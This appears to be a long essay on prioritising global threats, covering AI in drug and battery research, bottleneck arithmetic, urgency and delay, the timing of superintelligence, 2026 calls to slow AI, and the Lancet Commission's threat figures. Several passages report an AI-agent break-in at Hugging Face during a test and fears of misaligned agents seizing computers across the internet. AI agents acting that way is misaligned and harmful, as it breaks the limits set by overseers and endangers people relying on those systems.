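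The search for battery and solar materials resembles the search for antibiotics. Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI models and conventional simulation to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. They then used one of the 18 to build a working battery that needs up to 70% less lithium than existing designs. A working laboratory battery is still far from mass production, and some claims in this field have been overstated. DeepMind announced in 2023 that its models had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were likely to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

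Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, which requires holding a gas at over 100 million degrees inside a magnetic field. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a program in simulation to adjust the 19 magnetic coils of a real experimental reactor, and it held the gas in several useful shapes. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at a reactor in San Diego to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it. Controlling the gas is a serious problem, but engineers also need walls that survive years of bombardment, a supply of the rare fuel tritium, and a plant that produces more electricity than it uses.

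The IEA estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. In buildings, smarter heating and cooling could save about 300 TWh of electricity a year, a little under two thirds of what data centres used in 2025. These reductions are technically possible if companies and governments adopt the methods, but the IEA warns that nothing yet ensures they will. It thinks the total effect in 2035 could be marginal without better data, digital equipment and suitable rules.

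The benefit also depends on the kind of scarcity. AI could help a country use its grid better and so rely less on imported fuel, but it could not have reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Planners can use satellite images and AI to decide which villages should get a power line and which should get solar panels, though they would still have to pay for the lines and panels.

### The bottleneck formula

A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl suggested for computers in 1967 shows how much the slow stages matter. Suppose a process takes time *T*, and a new tool makes a fraction *f* of it *s* times faster. That part now takes *fT*/*s*, while the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

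speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and 30% of that time is laboratory work that AI makes ten times faster. The laboratory work falls from 3.6 years to about 0.4, but the other 8.4 years remain. The whole process now takes about 8.8 years, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
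|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once the laboratory stage is ten times faster, speeding it up further would barely shorten the whole process. Halving the length of the trials and approval would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast, even if the laboratory work did not change. Similarly, if coding is a third of a programmer's work, a tool that wrote all code instantly would make her at most 1.5 times as productive.

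The formula applies to the time one project takes, not to how many projects succeed. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* stresses this difference. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials proves safe and effective. If AI produced better candidates and raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though none would arrive sooner. Researchers could also run many projects at once. Neither gain appears in the table, so the figure of 1.4 times doesn't measure the full value of AI in medicine.

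### Whether AI could shorten the other stages

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up more than a small share of biological research. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would act as a biologist, directing robots or human assistants through experiments as well as analysing the data.

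Amodei thinks some limits would remain despite this. Cells take time to grow, data may be missing, and trials have to follow the law. But he expects powerful AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower work on animals. He also argues that a shortage of talent holds back major discoveries more than slow experiments do. Scientists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He very much doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

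Amodei's main claim about clinical trials is that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients. A drug that plainly works needs fewer patients and gets through approval faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did in about nine months. Amodei thinks a year or so per drug would be realistic. If so, the 12-year example would shrink to about 1.4 years, nearly nine times as fast. He and the sceptics can therefore use the same formula and differ only on the numbers to put in it.

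The vaccines are a favourable example, however, because governments had paid for them in advance and the virus was so common that trials collected enough cases within months. Resistant infections are harder to study. In two years, Achaogen enrolled only 39 patients in a trial of plazomicin against infections that resist carbapenems. Asimov Press says that AI needs results from human patients to learn what makes a good drug, so slow trials also delay improvements in the AI. Amodei says that new medicines, unlike many inventions, generally reach the people who need them. Antibiotics fit this pattern poorly, as Achaogen's bankruptcy showed.

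One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious because he assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it might become far more capable. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, suggested in the May newsletter *Import AI 458* that AI might soon be able to develop its own successor.

The evidence so far suggests that AI helps modestly with other problems. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, says it took its lung drug rentosertib from choosing a biological target to a first human trial in under 30 months, which is fast. The drug still had to go through ordinary trials, and in 2025 it gave promising results in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, too few to settle whether it works. Research by AI alone is less advanced. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026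 that AI agents had done all the engineering for two machine-learning studies, but the human researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected both results. Machine learning should be easier for AI than biology, because its experiments run on computers.

These results concern the AI of 2026, while Amodei was predicting the effects of a much more capable system. A funder choosing antibiotic projects for the next five years should assume that trials will take about as long as they do now. That assumption is much less safe for a plan that runs to 2050.

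### Usefulness and danger

If AI helped to cure most infections by 2040, that would be a very good reason to have developed it, but it would not show that the AI was safe. The chance that a system causes a catastrophe depends on what it can do, what it aims at and who controls it, and discovering an antibiotic changes none of these. AI could also be dangerous even if all its drugs failed, since a system can be poor at chemistry and very good at breaking into computers.

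A health minister who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% might decide that the cures AI could help find are worth the risk. People could reasonably disagree with how she weighs the two. But she would be wrong to lower her estimate to 0.5% because of the cures, since they don't make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who dismisses halicin, an antibiotic compound identified with AI, because he is afraid of AI makes a similar mistake, since the danger of AI doesn't affect whether the compound kills bacteria.

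The same ability can be both useful and dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, changed a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it searched for them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, which would have been harder than designing them. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) applies the point to AI in general, warning about the same "powerful AI" whose benefits he had described earlier. Clark likewise calls AI a tool for humanity's greatest challenges, but adds that continued success makes the tool more likely to become independent.

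People therefore need not accept or reject AI as a whole. The model that found halicin only scores molecules, so it could not take over anything. A government could fund many such programs while restricting the general systems that might escape control. This would mean giving up, or at least postponing, the much larger benefits that Amodei expects from general systems. Some people want those systems sooner because they might remove other dangers, but that is an argument about the order in which to do things.

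Slow adoption of AI offers less protection than it might seem to. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the "normal technology" essay and accepted its account of jobs, but thought AI might still be abnormally dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), agreeing that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For safety, they rely on resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software. They argue that restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up.

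Those defences would be worthwhile whether or not AI is a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. An AI system may therefore do harm before a company sells it or even finishes testing it.

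AI therefore belongs in two places in a budget. A program that predicts antibiotic resistance is a way to reduce deaths from infection, so its funding should be weighed against funding for vaccines, clean water and hospital hygiene. Research on keeping AI under control is a way to reduce the risk from AI. Counting both as "AI spending" would make the risk from AI look less neglected than it is.

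## Urgency and the order of action

Someone dividing a budget between problems also has to decide when to spend it. That depends on urgency, meaning how much is lost by acting later instead of now.

A threat's urgency can differ greatly from its severity (how bad it would be) and its nearness (how soon it will strike). The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which is about as severe as a threat can be, but people could wait a thousand years to start work on it and lose almost nothing. A hurricane due tomorrow is near, but its nearness is no reason to start designing stronger houses tonight. If a comet were due to hit the Earth in 60 years and deflecting it took 58 years, the work would be extremely urgent even though the collision was far off.

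### What makes delay costly

The simplest cause of urgency is harm that accumulates. Resistant infections kill over a million people a year, so if a health ministry delays a programme that works, people it would have saved will die. A two-year delay leads to about twice as many of these deaths as a one-year delay.

Delay can also be harmless for years, until the chance to act passes. A company can keep a trained AI model on its own computers, but once it publishes the model, it can't get all the copies back. Safety measures are also harder to add late. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks in the 1960s, when it already had thousands of weapons. According to Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.

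Mistakes matter more when nobody can correct them. A government that waits too long to build power lines can still build them later, but no later effort makes up for extinction. Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, because nobody could undo some actions, such as launching a superintelligent AI that then escaped control.

Some work takes a long time to produce results. If a new antibiotic takes 12 years to develop, a country that will need it in 2040 has to begin by 2028, even if its current drugs still work. Early work can also make later work more productive, as when a laboratory trains the people who will run its future experiments.

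### When to work on distant risks

In a 2014 essay, Ord asks when people should do the work that reduces existential risk, given that it will take decades. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict its form, its likelihood and how best to address it. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that policy mattered more, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

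Other kinds of work are worth more if done early, including finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction, training people, raising money and recruiting. Ord guesses that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Money, skills and influence also remain useful if people turn out to have worried about the wrong risk. Ord is less sure how much weight to give research that has to happen in stages. The business examples he knows of suggest starting only a couple of years earlier.

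Ord therefore advised building up people and resources first and leaving most specialist research until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Twelve years later, many experts expect it sooner, so the same reasoning favours much more direct work on AI than it did then. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with that uncertainty in mind.

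Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Ord that an early disaster deserves extra attention because fewer people will have worked on preventing it. Suppose 5,000 person-years of safety research will exist if dangerous AI arrives early, and 50,000 if it arrives late. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of research is worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if early arrival has a 10% chance, preparing for it is worth slightly more in expectation than preparing for the late case.

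In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests prioritizing risks that are soon, sudden and sharp, other things being equal. A risk that is soon leaves little time to learn more before acting. A sudden one unfolds too fast for people to respond once it has begun. A sharp one strikes at full size, with no smaller disasters beforehand as warnings.

Antibiotic resistance has none of these features to a high degree, since it is already here, grows slowly and has given decades of warning. An energy supply shock is sudden, but the oil crises of the 1970s provide a precedent. AI risk could be both soon and sudden. It now seems less sharp than it did when Ord's book came out in 2020, because incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give some warning. But such warnings help only if people act on them and if a larger failure would resemble the smaller ones that came before it.

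Ord's criteria identify risks that people are likely to address too late. They don't measure how much harm delay causes, so a slow problem with a cheap remedy can still be more urgent than a sudden one that nobody knows how to prevent.

### The case for waiting

A donor who waits can let her money grow as well as learn more. At 3% a year above inflation, it doubles in about 23 years. She gains by waiting only if the cost of good opportunities rises more slowly than her money grows. If saving a life costs $4,000 today, her $4,000 will have grown to about $7,200 in 20 years. If saving a life costs $10,000 by then, because the cheapest work is finished, she would have done more good by giving at once. And if the worst catastrophe happens before she gives, the fund will be worth nothing.

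When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen while the interest built up for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held over $6m between them. But borrowers had to have completed an apprenticeship, and demand for the loans had dwindled long before then. The money grew through compound interest as Franklin expected, but he decided too early what it was for.

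Governments can also commit themselves too early. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma: people can influence a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly argues that when a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, a pause made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria.

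The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse. A government can require companies to report dangerous incidents and drop the rule if the reports prove useless. A ban that has driven researchers abroad is much harder to undo.

### What ten years of delay would cost

Suppose problem X kills a million people every year, and a programme would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths, so a ten-year delay means a million.

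Problem Y kills nobody at present but has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in year ten. Starting work now would cut that chance by a tenth, to 1.8%. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, waiting until year ten would lose 16 million expected lives (0.002 × 8 billion), 16 times the loss from delaying work on X. If it would kill 100 million, the loss would be only 200,000 lives, a fifth of the loss from X. The two losses are equal if the disaster would kill 500 million.

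A deadline alone does not settle priority, because every version of Y has the same deadline. The probability of a disaster matters as much as its death toll. If the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion were 0.1% instead of 2%, delay on Y would add 800,000 expected deaths, slightly fewer than delay on X. A death in year ten has the same weight in these figures as one today, and discounting later deaths would reduce the figures for Y more than those for X.

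The harm from a shorter delay depends on how long the work takes. In the table, Y is the version that would kill 8 billion people.

| Work begins | Expected lives lost on X | Lost on Y if all ten years of work count equally | Lost on Y if two years of work are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 500,000 | 8 million | 0 |
| Year 8 | 800,000 | 12.8 million | 0 |
| Year 10 | 1 million | 16 million | 16 million |

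If two years of work are enough, Y is not urgent until year eight, even though it threatens far more people than X. A team that can handle only one problem at a time could spend two years on Y and eight on X, in either order, and save 800,000 people from X. Doing Y first protects against an early disaster, while doing it last gives the team time to learn more about it. Since nobody knows the date of a real disaster so precisely, the team would need a strong reason to expect useful new information to justify leaving Y until last.

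### Choosing which technology comes first

The order in which people develop technologies can matter too. Nick Bostrom has conjectured that unless scientific and technological progress effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous invention, but people may still be able to develop a protection against it first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. There was no strong reason for them to come after long sea voyages, and if Europeans had had them before reaching the Americas, they could have prevented massive epidemics there.

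Bostrom set out this idea, *differential technological development*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes it as changing the relative timing of inventions to reduce a particular risk. People can delay an invention that increases the risk, or speed up one that reduces it. The helpful invention may make the dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it. For example, cryptographers are developing new kinds of encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption.

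A quick, cheap test for resistant bacteria would be more useful if it arrived before the next new antibiotic, because doctors could then save the new drug for infections that older ones can't cure.

Speeding something up is often easier than stopping it. Sandberg concludes from a long list of historical bans that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and a single authority can enforce the rule. The most capable AI needs enormous data centres, so it meets the first condition. But many people want it, and no single authority governs every country that could build it.

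The number of people able to act also affects how likely an outcome is. If each of 100 laboratories has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The same arithmetic applies to useful inventions. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising an invention's value and paying for it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

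Solar power is an encouraging example of how early support can make a substitute for fossil fuels affordable sooner. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a ninth as much as it did at the start.

The main objection is that people are bad at predicting which inventions will be safe. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used that work to design a stealth bomber. Research on AI safety is also hard to classify. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, which may attract more money for building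 powerful models.

Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes predict an invention's effects and change its timing. They kept this modest claim in a revised version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), published in a peer-reviewed journal. The approach seems most useful where the helpful technology acts directly on the danger, as a diagnostic test or a vaccine does.

### Whether superintelligence should come early

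The same reasoning can support building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before other powerful technologies, since Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from them. If engineered diseases or other new weapons came first, humanity would have to survive them without that protection, and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too.

Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and engineered diseases have a 5% chance of doing so unless a superintelligence prevents it. If superintelligence comes first, humanity's chance of surviving is 90%. If the diseases come first, it is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. But if researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from AI, the chance becomes 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, and building superintelligence first is no longer an advantage.

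Humanity's chance of a good outcome is therefore the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it raises the chance of a good launch proportionally more than it lowers the chance of surviving until then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2021 model with essentially this rule.

Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity if launched today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, people should wait nearly 30 years before launching AI, until its risk is down to about 1%. If that chance is 1% a year, they should wait only about eight years and accept a risk of almost 9%. Launching early therefore makes sense only if the other dangers are large or safety research is slow.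 *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

The argument also depends on superintelligence removing the other dangers. Sandberg doubts that we can count on this. He points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, but we still invent things that we can't handle well. AI might also help people design new weapons before it helps anyone defend against them.

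Other problems are worth working on now even if superintelligence could eventually solve them, though some people conclude that such work can wait. If superintelligence arrived in ten years, the programme against X would already have saved a million people. A health minister who expects it that soon still has reason to work on infections, but also has a reason to prefer vaccines and hospital hygiene to a new drug that will take 12 years.

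### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. He compares humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without a dangerous operation, though the operation may also be fatal. Superintelligence might likewise kill people, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and it might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

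He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If it would give people only 60 remaining years, the limit is 33.3%.

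These limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay depends on how dangerous it is at first and how quickly the danger falls. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
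| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If it improves very quickly, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it barely improves, they gain little by waiting.

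The delays are short because Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during a year's wait. This rate seems too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most of them are old, but the model spreads their risk evenly over everyone. At 0.8% a year, the best delay for an AI whose risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year would be about ten years instead of eight months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because more of today's population will die each year as it ages.

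Whether someone benefits from haste also depends on their age. If superintelligence gave everyone 60 more years of life, someone with ten years left would live longer on average as long as the risk of death from it was below 83%, while someone with 50 years left would do so only if the risk was below 17%. Nobody could opt out of that risk the way a heart patient can refuse an operation.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after superintelligence becomes technically possible but before anyone puts it to full use, because researchers can then test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and that a ban on civilian work could drive development into secret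 military programmes.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. This reading is partly fair, since in some of Bostrom's scenarios the best course is to develop AI faster than would happen by default. But Bostrom says that he has left out the interests of future generations, which are central to longtermism, and that any overall judgement would need to include them.

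### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei calls for AI's abilities to grow more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which is the kind of reordering that Sandbrink and colleagues describe. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical level could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models.

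Anthropic's chief executive proposes that every leading AI company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would do little about AI that companies use internally to help build its successor.

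In November, Amodei proposed a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that he has in mind a period of 60 to 90 days in which a new model could not improve its own abilities autonomously. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. The company has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and plans to move another 100 employees into safety and security work.

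These delays matter to a company in a race, but they are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, Anthropic would need 26 models to gain a year from 14-day waits. With the waits he proposes for the law, it would need between four and six. A short wait may still be useful if evaluators find a serious fault in that time and can stop the model's use. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, but also that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

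Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He admits that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry but also speeds up the race by being ahead. That tension is hard to resolve without agreement between governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

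## Published rankings of global threats

Few governments or donors estimate the severity, likelihood and urgency of every threat themselves, so many start from a published list. These lists differ greatly. On one from October 2026, AI and nuclear war account for similar amounts of avoidable harm. In the best-known table of existential risks, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's future. Most of that difference arises because the first list measures avoidable harm and the second measures the likelihood of an existential catastrophe.

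### Counting healthy years to 2100

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health consists of 35 specialists in fields including medicine, economics and security. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, chairs it with Christopher Murray, whose institute at the University of Washington, IHME, produces the main estimates of deaths from antibiotic resistance. They launched their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

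For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100 and measured the difference between them in DALYs, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. For example, a disease that caused 9 billion DALYs in the worst future and 4 billion in the best would count as 5 billion, because no plausible policy would prevent the other 4 billion. The measure combines the size of a problem with how much of it people can change, which roughly correspond to the scale and tractability terms of the priority formula. It does not include the cost of making the change or how much others already spend.

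HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* gives three conditions for a "catastrophic" threat. It must be able to cause at least a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100, about twice the toll of Covid-19. There must also be enough data to model it, and policy must be able to make a real difference. Of the hundreds of threats the commission considered, 17 met all three conditions. The commission placed AI and nuclear war in an upper tier because they could cause extinction this century. The other 15 include antimicrobial resistance, obesity and air pollution.

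These conditions exclude some large problems. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commission left out ischaemic heart disease, the world's leading cause of death, because it already receives plenty of policy attention and money. High blood pressure, one of its main causes, is on the list. The commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely. It also omitted "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

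The table gives figures for seven of the 17 threats. The ranges come from *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare* on beppegrillo.it, the blog of an Italian comedian and politician. The blog is a weak source, but its central figures match those in the news reports.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
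| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13.0 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | not given |

The obesity figure of 23.1 billion is more than twice the figure for AI, although CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the two as about the same. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, the 23.1 billion covers high body weight, poor diet and lack of exercise together. CNN may have meant a narrower figure for body weight alone, though it doesn't mention one.

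Antimicrobial resistance must lie between the one-billion threshold and the 13.8 billion for income inequality, the third-largest entry. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from the US think tank CSIS, includes it among factors that "rank surprisingly high", so it may be well above the threshold. The 2024 burden study implies that resistance causes about 45 million DALYs a year, which gives a rough guess of 3.4 billion over 75 years. The gap between a good and a bad future could be smaller than that, or larger if the bad future is much worse than today.

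Energy scarcity's absence from the list doesn't mean it does less harm. Smoke from cooking and heating kills about 3 million people a year. If each of them lost only five healthy years, the toll would be 15 million DALYs a year, or over 1.1 billion by 2100 if nothing changed. Energy poverty could therefore have qualified as a threat of its own. The commission lists air pollution instead, which would normally include deaths from smoke. The list has no obvious place for the harm done when a clinic has no power for its refrigerator.

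The climate figure also depends on which futures are compared. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* gives it as the difference in years lost between 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. Existing and announced policies are projected to lead to 2.5–2.9°C. If the commission had used 2.7°C as its worst future, and harm rose in proportion to warming, the figure would be about 0.65 billion and climate change would miss the threshold. However, the 1.89 billion leaves out much of the harm from drought, failed harvests and displacement, which the commission could not fully measure.

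The commission says its figures are not a ranking. One good reason is that they overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, so preventing one stroke can count under both headings, and the 17 figures can't be added together. Most people with a budget to divide will still read the list as a ranking. Comparing two figures is less of a problem than adding them all, and the launch event's subtitle described a framework for "prioritizing action".

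### Where the figure for AI comes from

There has never been a worldwide AI disaster to project from, so the commission used forecasts. It reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces both figures to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The forecasts were therefore four years old when the commission published them, and predated ChatGPT's release.

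The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI of any kind, so its answers cover more than "malicious use". The commission's category is also broader than that label and covers most ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, including some that nobody intends. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage from the report that includes "loss of control" to AI systems that develop goals of their own, and Infobae also mentions cascading failures in hospitals and other essential services.

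The estimate depends heavily on which forecasters one believes. If everyone alive died and lost 50 healthy years on average, the toll would be about 400 billion DALYs. The specialists' 3% chance of that gives an expected loss of 12 billion, and the superforecasters' 0.4% chance gives 1.6 billion. The published 10.4 billion is much closer to the specialists' figure. This doesn't prove that the commission relied on the specialists, because disasters that leave survivors would add to both totals and some of the risk would remain even in the best future. But someone who trusts the superforecasters should probably expect a figure several times lower than the published one, perhaps about as large as the rough guess for antimicrobial resistance.

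Nuclear war and poor mental health have the same central figure, 9.35 billion healthy years lost, but their ranges differ. Poor mental health is certain to cause the loss of billions of healthy years, whereas the range for nuclear war starts at zero because a war may not happen. A health minister who wants dependable results would put mental health first, or nuclear war if the worst outcomes were the main concern.

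### What a count ending in 2100 misses

Measured in DALYs, extinction is only a very large number of deaths. A disaster that killed 99% of today's population would cause 396 billion DALYs, and one that killed everyone would cause 400 billion. These totals differ by only 1%, but Parfit considered extinction far worse than the death of 99% of people.

People who are never born add nothing to a count of DALYs, as the commission's figure for education illustrates. Dockrill reports that better schooling reduces the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since fewer births mean fewer people to fall ill. By the same reasoning, extinction in 2050 would prevent all the illness of the following 50 years. Nobody on the commission would call that a benefit, but counting DALYs provides no basis for rejecting the idea.

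Counting even a few centuries of future generations would change the ranking. In David Thorstad's model, a civilisation that faces a 20% risk of extinction every century has an expected future of only four more centuries. At 10 billion lives a century and 70 healthy years per life, extinction would lose 2.8 trillion DALYs among future people, seven times the loss among people now alive. If half of the 10.4 billion DALYs for AI comes from extinction risk, including future people raises AI's total to about 47 billion, twice the figure for obesity.

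That comparison still understates the harm from obesity, which might also last beyond 2100. If obesity caused as much harm in each of the next four centuries as the commission expects in this one, it would add over 120 billion DALYs. However, people in 2150 will be able to do something about obesity or resistant bacteria whatever we do now, whereas they could not reverse an extinction. Counting harm beyond 2100 therefore gives AI more relative weight only because some of the harm it might do is permanent. It would add much less weight to nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, so the two threats in the upper tier would no longer be nearly level. Anyone who thinks that failing to create people harms nobody has little reason to object to stopping the count at 2100.

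### The odds of an existential catastrophe

A table in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives his own estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The estimates cover only permanent harm.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
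| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

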